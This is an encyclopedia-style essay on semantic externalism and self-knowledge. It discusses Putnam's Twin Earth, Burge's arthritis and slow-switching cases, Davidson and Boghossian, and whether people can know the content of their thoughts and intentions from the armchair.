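# Semantic externalism and self-knowledge: knowing what one's thoughts are about and knowing what one intends

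## How a thinker's surroundings fix what a thought is about

Semantic externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave the best-known arguments for it in the 1970s, and Burge calls it anti-individualism. It conflicts with the view, which philosophers usually associate with René Descartes, that a person could have exactly the same thoughts whatever the outside world was like, and could know those thoughts while doubting everything else. Externalism makes knowledge of one's own thoughts harder to explain. People often know very little about the surroundings on which their thoughts depend, yet they seem to know what they are thinking and what they intend to do without investigating those surroundings.

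Philosophers distinguish the content of a mental state, which is what the state is about or says, from the attitude, which is the kind of state it is. One person may believe that the window is open, another may wish that it were and a third may fear that it is, but the content is the same for all three. Intending is also an attitude, that of being settled on doing something. Externalism, as Putnam and Burge argued for it, is a view about content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* compares content to a mosquito bite. Two red bumps could match in every detail of the skin, but only one would be a mosquito bite if only one came from a mosquito. Externalists think that, in a somewhat similar way, whether a thought is about water depends partly on something outside the thinker.

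### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, attacked two assumptions that he thought earlier theorists had both accepted without argument. The first was that knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, by which he meant a state that requires nobody but the subject to exist. Being jealous of a particular person, for example, does not count. The second was that the meaning of a word determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both assumptions were true, two speakers in the same psychological state would have to apply a word to the same things, but Putnam described a case in which they do not.

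Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is very like Earth, where people even speak English. But the liquid that fills its lakes and seas, falls as rain and quenches thirst is not H2O. It is a different compound, which Putnam calls XYZ and philosophers now also call twin water, and nobody can tell it from water at normal temperatures and pressures. The year is 1750, when neither planet has the chemistry to detect the difference. Oscar lives on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth, and we can suppose that they are exact duplicates, down to their feelings and the words that run through their heads. Both talk about "water", but Putnam holds that Oscar's word applies to H2O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ. He concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head", because the two men differ only in the liquid around them, and so their psychological state cannot by itself settle what the word applies to.

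Putnam argues that the word "water" already picked out H2O in 1750, before anyone had heard of hydrogen, because of how people explain such words. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" assumes that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what the community calls water. Whether another sample is the same liquid is a scientific question, which may take a long time to answer. An English speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken, and later chemists could correct the mistake without changing the word's meaning.

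Another of Putnam's examples does not depend on undiscovered scientific facts. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he said he had the same concept of both. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other speakers of his language used it for elms.

These arguments were about words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Burge and Colin McGinn soon pointed out that the same holds for thoughts. When Oscar thinks that water is wet, his thought is about water, and Twin Oscar's matching thought is about twin water.

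Putnam's story has to change when it is applied to thoughts instead of words. Farkas (2003), in *What Is Externalism?*, points out that Putnam let the twins share all their thoughts, which an argument that their thoughts differ cannot allow. The twins also can't be physical duplicates, since human bodies contain water. Farkas adds a case in which the hidden difference is inside the body. On Twin Earth, a different bacterium causes the disease that people there call "meningitis", with the same symptoms, and a sufferer in 1750 has no idea which bacterium he carries. On this account, the twins' situations must be indistinguishable from the subject's own point of view, so that if someone swapped the twins overnight, everything would appear the same to each of them in the morning. For questions about self-knowledge, this is a better boundary than the skin, because the problem comes from a difference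 that the thinker cannot notice, whether it is inside or outside the body.

### The arthritis patient

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge 1979) presents a three-step case that concerns thoughts from the start and involves no imaginary chemistry.

A man has many true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. One day he tells his doctor that he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

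Burge then describes the same man in a different community. From birth until he visits the doctor, his body goes through the same events, and he has the same pains, hears and speaks the same words, and says the same things to himself. But the doctors, dictionary writers and informed laymen around him use "arthritis" for various other ailments as well as arthritis, including the one in his thigh.

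In the second situation, nobody uses "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and it is hard to see how the man could have picked up the notion. Burge concludes that he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, that his father had arthritis, or anything else we would report with our word "arthritis". His beliefs are instead about some broader class of ailments. Although the man's entire bodily history and inner experience are the same in both situations, the contents of his beliefs differ because other people use the word differently.

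The argument depends partly on the patient's readiness to accept correction. He takes the doctor to have shown him something about arthritis, and does not insist that he was using the word with a private meaning. Burge thought that people generally take on this responsibility to the conventions of their language, and that the example would have worked as well with a great many other words, including action verbs. Action verbs matter for intentions because they usually describe what a person intends to do.

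The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets out a common pattern that Burge later described in such arguments. People can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature. In surroundings where a different kind fits all the same beliefs and habits, such a person will think about that other kind. The argument does not require every thinker to have encountered the thing, since one can acquire the concept of water through contact with water, by hearing about it from others, or by working out a theory of it. Burge's conclusion holds only where the thinker cannot acquire the concept in any of these ways.

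### Chicory and endive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) takes a real-world example from Peter Ludlow's work. According to the Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary's entries for *chicory* and *endive*, British "chicory" is a small pale green plant with bitter leaves that North Americans call "endive", while British "endive" is a plant with curly green leaves that North Americans call "chicory". A Londoner and a Chicagoan who know only that chicory is a bitter salad leaf, and could not pick it out on a market stall, might be alike in every inner respect that matters when each says that chicory is delicious. But they are praising different plants, and if externalism is right, they have different beliefs.

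Actual usage is less consistent than a dictionary entry suggests. Davidson (2014), in *Chicory and Endive*, lists "chicory" among the American names for both species. When a speaker's community uses a name this inconsistently, there may be no settled answer to which plant the speaker has in mind. The example still works, because it needs only two communities that differ firmly about one plant, but a thinker's surroundings can also leave the content of a thought vague.

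### Those who disagree

Some philosophers accept the cases but restrict the conclusion. They hold that thoughts also have narrow content, which depends only on the thinker's internal state, so Oscar and Twin Oscar share it. David Chalmers and others have defended an account on which narrow content is a function that takes surroundings as input and gives ordinary, externally fixed content as output. Defenders of narrow content can say that nothing outside the thinker prevents him from knowing it. That may be so, but it would not explain how Oscar knows the ordinary content of his thought, the part that concerns water.

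Others reject externalism, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their main objections. Eddy Zemach argued that Putnam had merely stipulated what "water" meant in 1750, since pointing at a sample then would not have singled out H2O. D. H. Mellor added that people choose samples to fit what they already know of a kind, so the samples can hardly fix the meaning. Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal challenged the arthritis example. A man who thinks he can have arthritis in his thigh will draw odd inferences about it, and Bach takes these inferences as evidence that the man has some notion other than arthritis, the same one in both communities. Jerry Fodor and McGinn objected that twins behave alike and psychologists would explain their behavior in the same way, so a difference in content seems to add nothing to the explanation. Edouard Machery and colleagues surveyed people's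 intuitions about such cases, found that they vary, and concluded that intuitions do not settle which theory of reference is right.

Externalists have replies to all of these. They can answer Zemach by repeating Putnam's point that a speaker may intend a word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as this, and leave others to find out what that is. Burge allows that the arthritis patient has some further notion that fits his own understanding, but denies that it replaces the public one. The critics have a fair case here, because it is unclear how badly someone can misunderstand a word and still think with the concept it expresses. The objection has less force against the chicory example, because the Londoner and the Chicagoan misunderstand nothing and draw no odd inferences. They are merely ignorant, as most people are about most of what they talk about. Externalism is now the more popular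 view, though John Searle and Noam Chomsky are also among those who reject its arguments.

### Two claims that seem to conflict

The debate about self-knowledge begins by granting externalism and asking what it costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the puzzle as a tension between two claims:

- The content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings.
- A thinker can know from the armchair what content their thoughts have.

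The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* defines armchair knowledge as knowledge gained by means other than the five senses, such as knowledge of mathematics or knowing by introspection that one is bored. Externalism seems to clash with the claim that we can know our own thoughts this way because, if a thinker's surroundings help to fix the content of a thought, the thinker would seem to need to investigate those surroundings to learn that content.

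In that bare form the argument is too quick, as most parties to the debate agree. A person can know something without knowing the conditions that make the knowledge possible. For example, one can see that it is raining without knowing how eyes work. So incompatibilists, who think that externalism cannot be combined with armchair knowledge of one's thoughts, need a better argument, and compatibilists, who think that it can, need to explain how.

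The kind of self-knowledge at stake also matters. In *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), by Byrne and Boyle, Alex Byrne distinguishes two ways people's access to their own minds may be special. Access is privileged if people's beliefs about their own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. It is peculiar if they have a way of finding out about their own states that they cannot use on anyone else. Neither entails the other. Gilbert Ryle held that people learn about their own minds by observing their own behavior. If he was right, people would still have privileged access, because they are around to observe themselves more often than others are, but their access would not be peculiar. Someone might also have a private inner way of finding out that was wrong half the time, which would make their access peculiar but not privileged. Winokur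 (2022) adds that self-knowledge seems to have these two features systematically but not universally.

Byrne's distinction narrows the puzzle. Even if Oscar had to look at the world to find out what he was thinking, he might do it better than anyone else could. The immediate threat from externalism is to peculiar access, the idea that he has his own method, which bypasses the evidence others must use. First-person authority is the special standing that other people give to someone's word about what they think, want or intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* lists it separately from how secure the knowledge is and from the method that yields it.

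### Slow switching

In 1988, Burge introduced the thought experiment that puts the most pressure on armchair knowledge. While Oscar sleeps, secret agents carry him from Earth to Twin Earth. He wakes and notices no difference. For a while, his word "water" still refers to the liquid he grew up with. But he now drinks XYZ, washes in it and talks about it with his neighbors, and externalists hold that after long enough, both his word and his thoughts are about twin water. Nothing in his experience marks the change. If someone told him about the two planets and asked which liquid he was thinking about, he could not answer from the armchair. He lacks comparative knowledge of content, the ability to tell his thought apart from a similar thought with different content.

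The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* describes two main readings of what has happened to Oscar's concepts. On the replacement reading, which is the usual one, a concept of twin water replaces his concept of water. When he recalls swimming as a boy, he now thinks he swam in twin water, which he never did. On the addition reading, which Burge, Paul Boghossian and John Gibbons favor, he keeps the old concept and gains a new one. His childhood memories are still about water, but when he asks a waiter on Twin Earth for a glass of "water", he is asking for twin water. His word has become ambiguous without his knowing it. Alternatively, the new concept might cover both liquids, or there might be no fact about which concept a given use of the word expresses.

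Few externalists have tried to choose between the readings, and Jane Heal showed why the choice is hard. Suppose Oscar remarks that water is all he drinks now, though years ago he drank it with gin. He seems to use the word in one sense throughout. Someone who starts from the drink in front of him will conclude that he means twin water both times, and someone who starts from the remembered gin will conclude that he means water both times. Neither starting point obviously takes priority. Heal suggests that the switch is complete when samples from the new planet, which Oscar remembers and can recognize again, have replaced the old ones as the standard for what counts as "water". Sanford Goldberg proposes to interpret Oscar by his present surroundings unless there is a reason not to, such as his having only just arrived. An intention to report a particular event on Earth can also be such a reason,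 at least if Oscar would reject the Twin Earth reading once he learned of the move.

The choice affects what Oscar can be said to remember, and Boghossian based an objection to externalism on what a person remembers after an unnoticed switch. Burge's reply to the puzzle concerns the present moment. He argues that whichever liquid Oscar's thought is about, his thought about that thought has the same content.

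### Four questions an agent can ask

Content is only one of the things about which an agent might need self-knowledge. Suppose that Oscar, after many years on Twin Earth, gets up and walks to the sink with a glass. He could ask himself:

- What is my thought about?
- What kind of state is it?
- What would fulfil my aim?
- What am I now doing?

Oscar can be in a good position to answer one question about his thought or action and a poor position to answer another. The switching story raises doubt about whether his thought is about water or twin water. Even without that doubt, he might wonder whether he is settled on having a drink or only toying with the idea, which is a question about his attitude. He may also be quite sure that he intends to drink what he calls "water" and yet be unable to say which liquids would fulfil that intention. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have said. And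 what he is now doing depends on the world at that moment as well as on his mind. If someone has connected the tap to a tank of gin, Oscar is filling his glass with gin, whatever he intends and however well he knows his intention.

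## Burge's view: thinking about one's own thought secures its content

Burge replied to the puzzle in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988), where he also described slow switching. He began with Descartes's observation that nobody can think "I am now thinking" and be wrong. *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004), a set of lecture notes on the paper, quotes a longer example from Burge: "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration". Anyone who makes this judgement must be thinking that writing requires concentration, and since that is all the person claims, making the judgement makes it true. Burge called such judgements self-verifying and named them basic self-knowledge.

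Here, "thinking" something requires only entertaining it, so a person can think that writing requires concentration without believing it.

### One content, which occurs once

A self-verifying judgement contains the thought it reports, so the two can't fail to match, unlike a photograph and the scene it shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* compares this to writing, since nobody can write "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing "water is wet".

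Suppose that Oscar has lived on Twin Earth long enough for his word "water" to express a concept of twin water, and that he judges "I am thinking that water is wet". He would be wrong if he were thinking that twin water is wet but judging that he was thinking that water is wet. This cannot happen, because he uses the word "water" only once in the judgement. The word expresses the concept of twin water, so he is thinking that twin water is wet and judging that he is thinking that. If he had never left Earth, he would have been thinking that water is wet and judging that he was. His surroundings affect which of the two judgements he makes, but they cannot produce a mismatch between the judgement and the thought. *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge* (Kraay 2002) quotes a passage in which Burge describes the judgement as "logically locked" onto the content it contains.

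Externalists sometimes say that the environment fixes the content of both the thought and the judgement about it. Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, finds this unhelpful because it suggests two processes that might have different results. Someone could then ask how Oscar knows, without investigating, that the results agree. Gibbons prefers to say that the environment fixes the content of the thought before Oscar reflects on it, and the thought then fixes the content of the judgement.

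Burge's explanation of why a judgement about one's own thought must get that thought's content right needs a small repair. He attributed this guarantee to self-reference, expressed in the judgement by the phrase "with this very thought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by the philosopher T. Parent that self-reference ties the judgement only to itself, not to the thought that water is wet. The remedy is to drop the phrase and rely only on the fact that the judgement contains the thought it is about.

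### Knowing without knowing the conditions

Oscar doesn't know what makes his thought a thought about water, but Burge thought he could still know that he was thinking about water. Burge compared this to perception, where people can know by looking that there is a barn in front of them without first ruling out a painted barn front put up to fool them.

The comparison does not yet show how Oscar knows his thought. The lecture notes illustrate this with the property of standing to the left of a table. Everyone accepts that people cannot discover by introspection alone whether they have that property. Introspection does not reveal the difference between a thought about arthritis and a thought about some slightly broader ailment either, yet a person can know which thought they are having without investigating their surroundings. They can know this because the judgment contains the thought it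 is about. Someone can judge "I am thinking that arthritis is painful" only while having that thought, whereas they can judge "I am to the left of a table" anywhere in the room.

For the same reason, Burge held that basic self-knowledge is more secure than perception. A barn and a judgement about it are separate things, and a good enough fake can produce the judgement without the barn. Burge called such a mistake a brute error, meaning one that involves no malfunction or failure of reason in the person who makes it. He thought basic self-knowledge was immune to brute error. If someone had replaced all the water on Earth with XYZ long before Oscar was born, Oscar would have had a different thought, and his judgement about that thought would have been true.

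Burge could therefore agree with Descartes that these judgements are certain but reject the conclusion Descartes drew from their certainty. People can think about their own thoughts without thinking about the physical world, but it does not follow that the thoughts could exist without any relation to that world. *Externalism and Authoritative Self-Knowledge* (1998) describes Burge as separating externalism, a metaphysical claim about what makes a thought the thought it is, from first-person authority, which concerns what people have a right to claim they know.

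### Davidson on knowing what one means

The American philosopher Donald Davidson had defended a similar conclusion a year earlier, in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He agreed with Putnam and Burge that a thinker's history of contact with the world partly fixes the content of thoughts, and he offered a new thought experiment. Lightning destroys Davidson's body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. This Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it means nothing by the sounds it makes and has no thoughts, because it has no history of contact with houses, friends or anything else. It could acquire thoughts over time.

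Davidson traced the apparent threat to self-knowledge to two assumptions. One is that if we identify a thought by its relation to something outside the head, the thought is not wholly in the head. The other is that people have first-person authority only about what is wholly in the head. He rejected the first by comparing thoughts to sunburn, which is a condition of the skin even though it counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Likewise, a belief could be a state of someone's head even though that person's past makes it a belief about water.

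Davidson saw that the comparison with sunburn raises a further difficulty. A doctor who examined only the skin could not tell sunburn from an identical burn with another cause, and a thinker who looks only inward might seem to be in the same position. Davidson replied that thinkers are in a different position because they do not examine anything. He blamed the difficulty on a picture of the mind as a theater, in which having a thought means having an object before the mind, and he proposed to give up that picture. Nobody knows everything about any object, so if thoughts were such objects, people could always mistake one for another.

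In its place, Davidson offered an explanation that starts from how people understand one another. He considered two people who share no language and have to learn to communicate. The listener has only the speaker's sounds and what is happening around them both to go on. If seeing the moon, and nothing else, leads the speaker to accept a certain sentence, it probably means something like "there's the moon". The listener may get this wrong. The speaker can be wrong on a particular night, but she cannot be wrong most of the time about what her words apply to, because they get their meaning from what she regularly applies them to. So the listener has to interpret her, and she has no comparable task.

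The two views have the same result for Oscar. Someone who grew up on Earth and someone who grew up on Twin Earth will answer the question "What do you believe is in the glass?" with the same words, and both will report their beliefs correctly. If secret agents have just swapped them, both will be wrong about what is in the glass but still right about what they believe.

Burge's guarantee has no exceptions, but it covers only judgements that contain the thought they report. Davidson defended a broader but weaker claim, the presumption that people usually know what they believe, want and intend. He allowed that they can make mistakes and deceive themselves.

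Burge and Davidson also disagreed about the arthritis patient. Davidson had once believed that only inflammation from calcium deposits counted as arthritis. On Burge's view, if Davidson and a better-informed friend had both said "Carl has arthritis", they would have expressed the same belief. Davidson denied this because anyone reporting the two opinions to a distant doctor would have to add what Davidson took arthritis to be, which he thought showed that the simple report was not quite right. He also worried that Burge's view threatened first-person authority. If other people's linguistic habits fixed his thoughts in the way Burge described, he would be partly wrong about his own beliefs whenever he half understood a word.

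The 1988 paper contains a reply to that fear. Burge distinguished knowing that one is thinking something from being able to explicate it, which requires stating correctly what falls under the concept. The patient cannot explicate "arthritis", but his judgement about his thought uses the same half-understood concept as the thought itself, so he is right that he is thinking about arthritis. This protects knowledge of content from Davidson's objection, but it does not settle whether the patient has the public concept, and Davidson may still be right about that.

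Davidson's explanation also assumes that a speaker knows he holds a sentence true and doesn't merely hope it is. In an earlier essay, *First Person Authority*, Davidson considered his own utterance of "Wagner died happy". He assumed that he and his listener both know that he holds this sentence true, and asked what else each needs to know what he believes. He needs only to know what his sentence means, which speakers generally do, while the listener has to work it out. This explains how he knows what he believes, given that he already knows he holds the sentence true.

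### From guaranteed truth to knowledge

A judgement can be certain to be true without being much of an achievement. Nobody can say "I exist" or "I am here now" falsely, but one question in the lecture notes is whether people who say these things are always justified. Kraay defends Burge against the charge of inconsistency but concludes that Burge's theory explains very little.

Burge gave a fuller answer in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996). An entitlement, in his sense, is a right to rely on a belief, and a person can have that right without being able to explain or defend it. Most people are entitled to trust their eyes, for instance, though few could say why. Burge argued that people are entitled to rely on judgements about their own thoughts because they can reason critically, which means treating their reasons as reasons and checking whether they are good.

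Suppose a woman believes that a bridge is safe because her neighbor told her so, and then asks whether the neighbor would know. To review her belief, she has to judge what she believes and on what grounds. If such judgements did not normally amount to knowledge, her review would give her no rational control over her beliefs, since she might be weighing reasons she did not have. But people do control their beliefs by reviewing them. Burge concluded that they must be entitled to the judgements about their own thoughts that such review requires, and he held that Oscar keeps this entitlement even after a slow switch.

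Christopher Peacocke objected that critical reasoning may be able to use people's judgements about their thoughts because they are already entitled to them, rather than their being entitled to them because critical reasoning needs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the objection to the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Peacocke's alternative seems more plausible. A court may need a witness's evidence, but it relies on her because she was in a position to see what happened. If Peacocke's alternative is right, Burge's argument shows that people have the entitlement but does not explain why they have it.

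Most incompatibilists agree that people know their own thoughts, and conclude that externalism must be false. The argument that critical reasoners must have self-knowledge therefore gives them no reason to change their minds. To answer them, Burge must explain how people could have self-knowledge if externalism is true, and for that he has to rely on containment.

Other compatibilists have tried to explain the entitlement without mentioning critical reasoning. Peacocke appeals to the fact that the judgement reuses the same concepts that occur in the thought. Gibbons and Jessica Brown appeal to reliability, since a method that cannot go wrong is perfectly reliable. Goldberg and Parent say that self-verifying judgements count as knowledge if the thinker notices at the time that they are self-verifying. Each proposal could replace Burge's account of the entitlement without changing his claim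 about containment.

Larkin also argues, in *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, that the entitlement covers too much, because combined with immunity to brute error it would give people privileged access to facts about their surroundings as well as their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* raises the opposite worry, that self-verifying judgements are too "hollow" for the role Burge gave them, because they would not keep Oscar from simple errors of logic. If he now has concepts of both liquids, he might reason that water filled the lake of his childhood, that water fills this glass, and that the same liquid therefore fills both. He could judge correctly what he was thinking at each step and still not notice that he had used two concepts. This is a problem for the 1996 argument in particular, since catching bad inferences is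 one of the main purposes of critical reasoning.

### Knowing a thought and comparing it with another

In *Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Skepticism* (1994), Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens proposed that the debate had failed to distinguish knowing directly what one is thinking from comparative knowledge of content, which they defined as knowing directly, of any two of one's thoughts, whether they have the same content. They conceded that externalism is incompatible with comparative knowledge but argued that it is compatible with knowing directly what one is thinking. Oscar cannot tell by reflection whether the thought he expresses today with "water is wet" has the same content as the one he expressed with those words ten years ago, but it does not follow that he doesn't know what he is thinking today.

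People may never have had unlimited comparative knowledge. A cook might buy a herb as "cilantro" in one shop and as "coriander" in another, and take them for different herbs. If the two words express the same concept, she has pairs of thoughts with the same content without realizing it, even though she has not been moved to another planet. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* argues that problems about comparative content count just as much against individualism, the rival view that content depends on the individual alone. If so, these problems are no reason to prefer individualism to externalism.

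Anthony Brueckner's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, challenges the separation. Suppose that Oscar knows from the armchair that he is thinking that water is wet. It follows that he is not thinking that twin water is wet. If people can know whatever they recognize as following from what they already know, Oscar should be able to know this from the armchair too. But once somebody raises the possibility of a switch, he cannot be confident that he is not thinking about twin water. Brueckner concluded that Oscar did not know from the armchair what he was thinking.

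The usual reply is that knowledge requires ruling out only the alternatives that are relevant in the circumstances. A driver in ordinary countryside knows she is looking at a barn, even if she couldn't have told it from a painted front, because there are no painted fronts nearby. For nearly everyone who thinks about water, twin water is likewise not a relevant alternative. The reply is less helpful for someone who travels between the planets, like the traveler in Boghossian's objection.

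### Does containing a content amount to knowing it?

Someone could grant that the judgement contains the content and still deny that the thinker thereby knows the content. Some reports are bound to be accurate yet show no understanding. For example, someone who knows no Latin could say "I am now saying" and then read a Latin sentence off a wall. She would be right without knowing what she was saying.

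Burge can answer that this woman is only producing words. Basic self-knowledge requires a person to think the thought, and nobody can do that without some grasp of the concepts in it. Oscar has some grasp of the concept of water, since he expects wet things to dry in the sun, goes to the sink when he is thirsty and recognizes puddles. It is harder to say how much grasp he needs. Quassim Cassam has suggested that the victim of a slow switch understands her own thought too poorly to know it. But if understanding water required being able to say what distinguishes it from every possible substitute, nobody in 1750 would have known what they were thinking when they thought about water, which is hard to believe. The objection rules out a purely mechanical version of Burge's view but does not settle how much understanding is required.

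Parent (2015), in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*, objects that accounts like Burge's show at best that a woman can know that she is thinking that "water is wet". They do not yet show how she can know what she is thinking, which was the question in the slow-switching cases. Similarly, a blindfolded passenger can say "I am here" with complete confidence and have no idea where she is.

Parent then repairs the view. He says that knowing one's thought is about water need not involve knowing that water exists. He also borrows Steven Boër and William Lycan's idea that whether someone "knows what" depends on the purpose. A waiter may know who ordered the soup well enough to bring it to the right table, but not well enough to help the police find him. In the same way, Oscar knows what he is thinking well enough to tell it from a thought about gin, or to tell his neighbor what is on his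 mind. According to Parent, Oscar can still know this for some purposes when the possibility of XYZ is relevant. This answer seems reasonable, but it means the incompatibilist is partly right, because Oscar still does not know what he is thinking for the purpose of saying which of the two liquids his thought is about.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Boghossian pointed out that Burge's method covers few states of mind, and the lecture notes list the gaps. It does not cover long-standing beliefs and desires, because judging that one has such a belief does not bring the belief about. It also misses some passing states, such as fear, because nobody becomes afraid by judging "I am afraid". When Oscar judges that he was thinking about water a moment ago, the thought inside his judgement is a present one, and the earlier thought might have been different. Burge later gave a separate account of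 such cases, based on what he called preservative memory. The guarantee extends only to thoughts that a person is consciously having at the time. The lecture notes observe that Burge seems to assume through much of the paper that he is explaining self-knowledge in general, although one of his footnotes is more cautious.

The guarantee does not cover intentions either. Suppose Oscar judges "I intend to drink water". To judge this he must think of drinking water, so his judgement contains the content "drink water", with whatever concept "water" expresses on the planet he is on. But making this judgement does not make him intend to drink anything. He may be toying with the idea, or mistaking a wish for a decision. He is then wrong about his attitude but not about the content, since drinking water is what he wrongly takes himself to intend.

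Gibbons explains why the two parts of the judgement differ. The belief that the water is boiling and the desire that it be boiling have the same content. Reflecting on the belief requires the concept of belief, and reflecting on the desire requires the concept of desire, but neither concept is part of the content of the original state. The judgement can therefore take the concepts of water and boiling from the state it is about, but it has to get the concept of belief or desire from somewhere else. Gibbons does not explain how people know which attitude they have, and calls this the harder question.

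With intentions, even the content is less secure than in Burge's own examples. When Oscar judges that he is thinking of drinking water, the thought is part of the judgement. An intention is a separate state that he may have formed long before. Suppose he resolved on Earth to drink water every morning, and the resolution still concerns water. If he now judges "I intend to drink water" using a concept of twin water, his judgement does not match his resolution, and containment does not prevent this. Gibbons's account might prevent it, since he holds that a conscious state causes the judgement about it and so fixes the judgement's content. But the match would then depend on the right causal connection between the resolution and the judgement, rather than on logic alone.

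## Boghossian's objection: an unnoticed change of surroundings

Paul Boghossian accepted that judgements like "I am thinking that water is wet" are bound to be true, but he doubted that they amount to knowledge. In *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), he argued that if a thought has its content because of its relations to other things, there seems to be no way for people to know what they are thinking. He called this a paradox, because premises that seem acceptable lead to the conclusion that people don't know their own thoughts, which nobody can accept. He thought that the ordinary conception of a person and the idea of acting intentionally both presuppose self-knowledge. He wanted to find out what makes self-knowledge possible, but admitted that he did not yet know.

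### Inference, observation or nothing

Boghossian considered three ways people might know their thoughts: by inferring them from other beliefs, by observing them inwardly, or without any evidence.

Suppose it occurs to a woman that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias. She knows at once that she has thought this. She cannot have inferred it from her behavior, as Ryle's view would require, because the thought has not yet affected her behavior. Boghossian added an argument for those who hold that a belief is justified only if it is reasonable from the believer's own point of view. On that view, someone who bases one belief on another must know that she has the other belief. If all self-knowledge came from inference, she could know that she had one belief only if she already knew that she had a second, and she could know that only if she already knew that she had a third, and so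 on without end, so some self-knowledge must be direct.

Inner observation seems a more natural explanation, since people often seem to catch their thoughts as they occur. Boghossian objected on the principle that nobody can discover a thing's relational properties, the ones it has because of how it stands to other things, just by inspecting it. Coins are only an apparent counterexample. Being a dime depends on an economic system, and people can see that a coin is a dime only because the mint stamps the value on it. If all coins looked alike, and each was worth five or ten cents depending on which mint had made it, nobody could tell a coin's value by looking. Boghossian compared thoughts to these unmarked coins, because nothing in a thought about water, taken by itself, marks it as being about water rather than twin water.

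This argument also threatens most theories that reject externalism. Philosophers who think that content depends only on what is inside the head usually say that it depends on a thought's role, meaning what causes the thought and what other thoughts and actions it leads to. Causes and effects are relations too, so to observe that a thought was about water and not gin, a thinker would have to observe its typical causes and effects. Hume had pointed out that nobody can observe a thing's causes and effects by inspecting the thing itself. Boghossian concluded that the problem existed before Putnam invented Twin Earth, and that giving up externalism would not remove it. His only example of a theory that escaped the problem was the old empiricist view that thoughts are mental images, which hardly anyone still believes.

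The remaining possibility is that self-knowledge is based on nothing. Anyone who thinks "I am here now" is right and needs no evidence, and Burge's self-verifying judgements are similar. Boghossian objects that self-knowledge in general looks like an achievement. People can pay more or less attention to their thoughts, adults usually report them better than children, and everyone sometimes overlooks or misjudges them. These differences are easy to explain if people need evidence about their own minds, since some are better placed than others to get it. Kraay replies that Burge can accept all this, because so few judgements are self-verifying that there is plenty of room for mistakes.

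### When twin water becomes a relevant alternative

Boghossian agreed that people need to exclude only the relevant alternatives, roughly those that their circumstances make a real possibility, and that twin water is not normally one of them. But what is relevant depends on the facts, not on what the person believes. If a woman's town is full of forged dimes, she does not know that the dime in her hand is genuine until she can exclude forgery, even if she has never heard of counterfeit money. Boghossian therefore imagined a traveler who is slowly switched back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth, so that twin water is a relevant alternative for him. Boghossian argued that the traveler could exclude it only by reasoning from evidence about his surroundings, which he does not have, and concluded that the traveler does not know what he is thinking, even while he is thinking it.

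Gibbons denies that the traveler has to reason about alternatives. He imagines someone who sees a duck on a pond where there are also decoys. If the decoys are so lifelike that she would have taken one for a duck, she doesn't know that she is looking at a duck. If they are so crude that she would have recognized one at once, she does know, even though she hasn't reasoned about decoys. According to Gibbons, her knowledge depends on what she would have believed if the alternative had been true. If the traveler had been thinking about twin water, he would have correctly judged that he was.

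Unlike the woman, who can tell ducks from decoys, the traveler still can't tell his thoughts apart, even though he is right about them. Whether he knows what he is thinking depends on what knowledge requires. Mulnix (2011), in *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*, defends incompatibilism and points out that if the thinker's internal state must supply the justification, that state would have to differ when the thought was about twin water, but by hypothesis it is the same. Gibbons's reply therefore works best for those who think that a reliable connection between a fact and a belief is enough for knowledge.

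Ted Warfield also replies to Boghossian, but grants everything he says about the traveler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warfield argues that the case shows only that externalism does not guarantee armchair knowledge of one's thoughts. To show that the two are incompatible, Boghossian would have to show that nobody could have such knowledge if externalism were true. Similarly, forged dimes in one town do not prevent people elsewhere from knowing that they have a dime.

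Peter Ludlow answered that switches happen all the time, because people move between groups that use the same word differently. For example, an American may settle in London and begin to talk about "chicory", or a philosopher may move between circles that use "pragmatism" for different doctrines. If such changes are common enough, he argued, they are relevant even for someone who has not undergone one, just as forgeries in circulation cast doubt on genuine coins. Keith Butler added an example about physical surroundings. If a brand of cola has a slightly different recipe in Europe and America, someone who drinks it on both continents might acquire two concepts of cola without realizing it.

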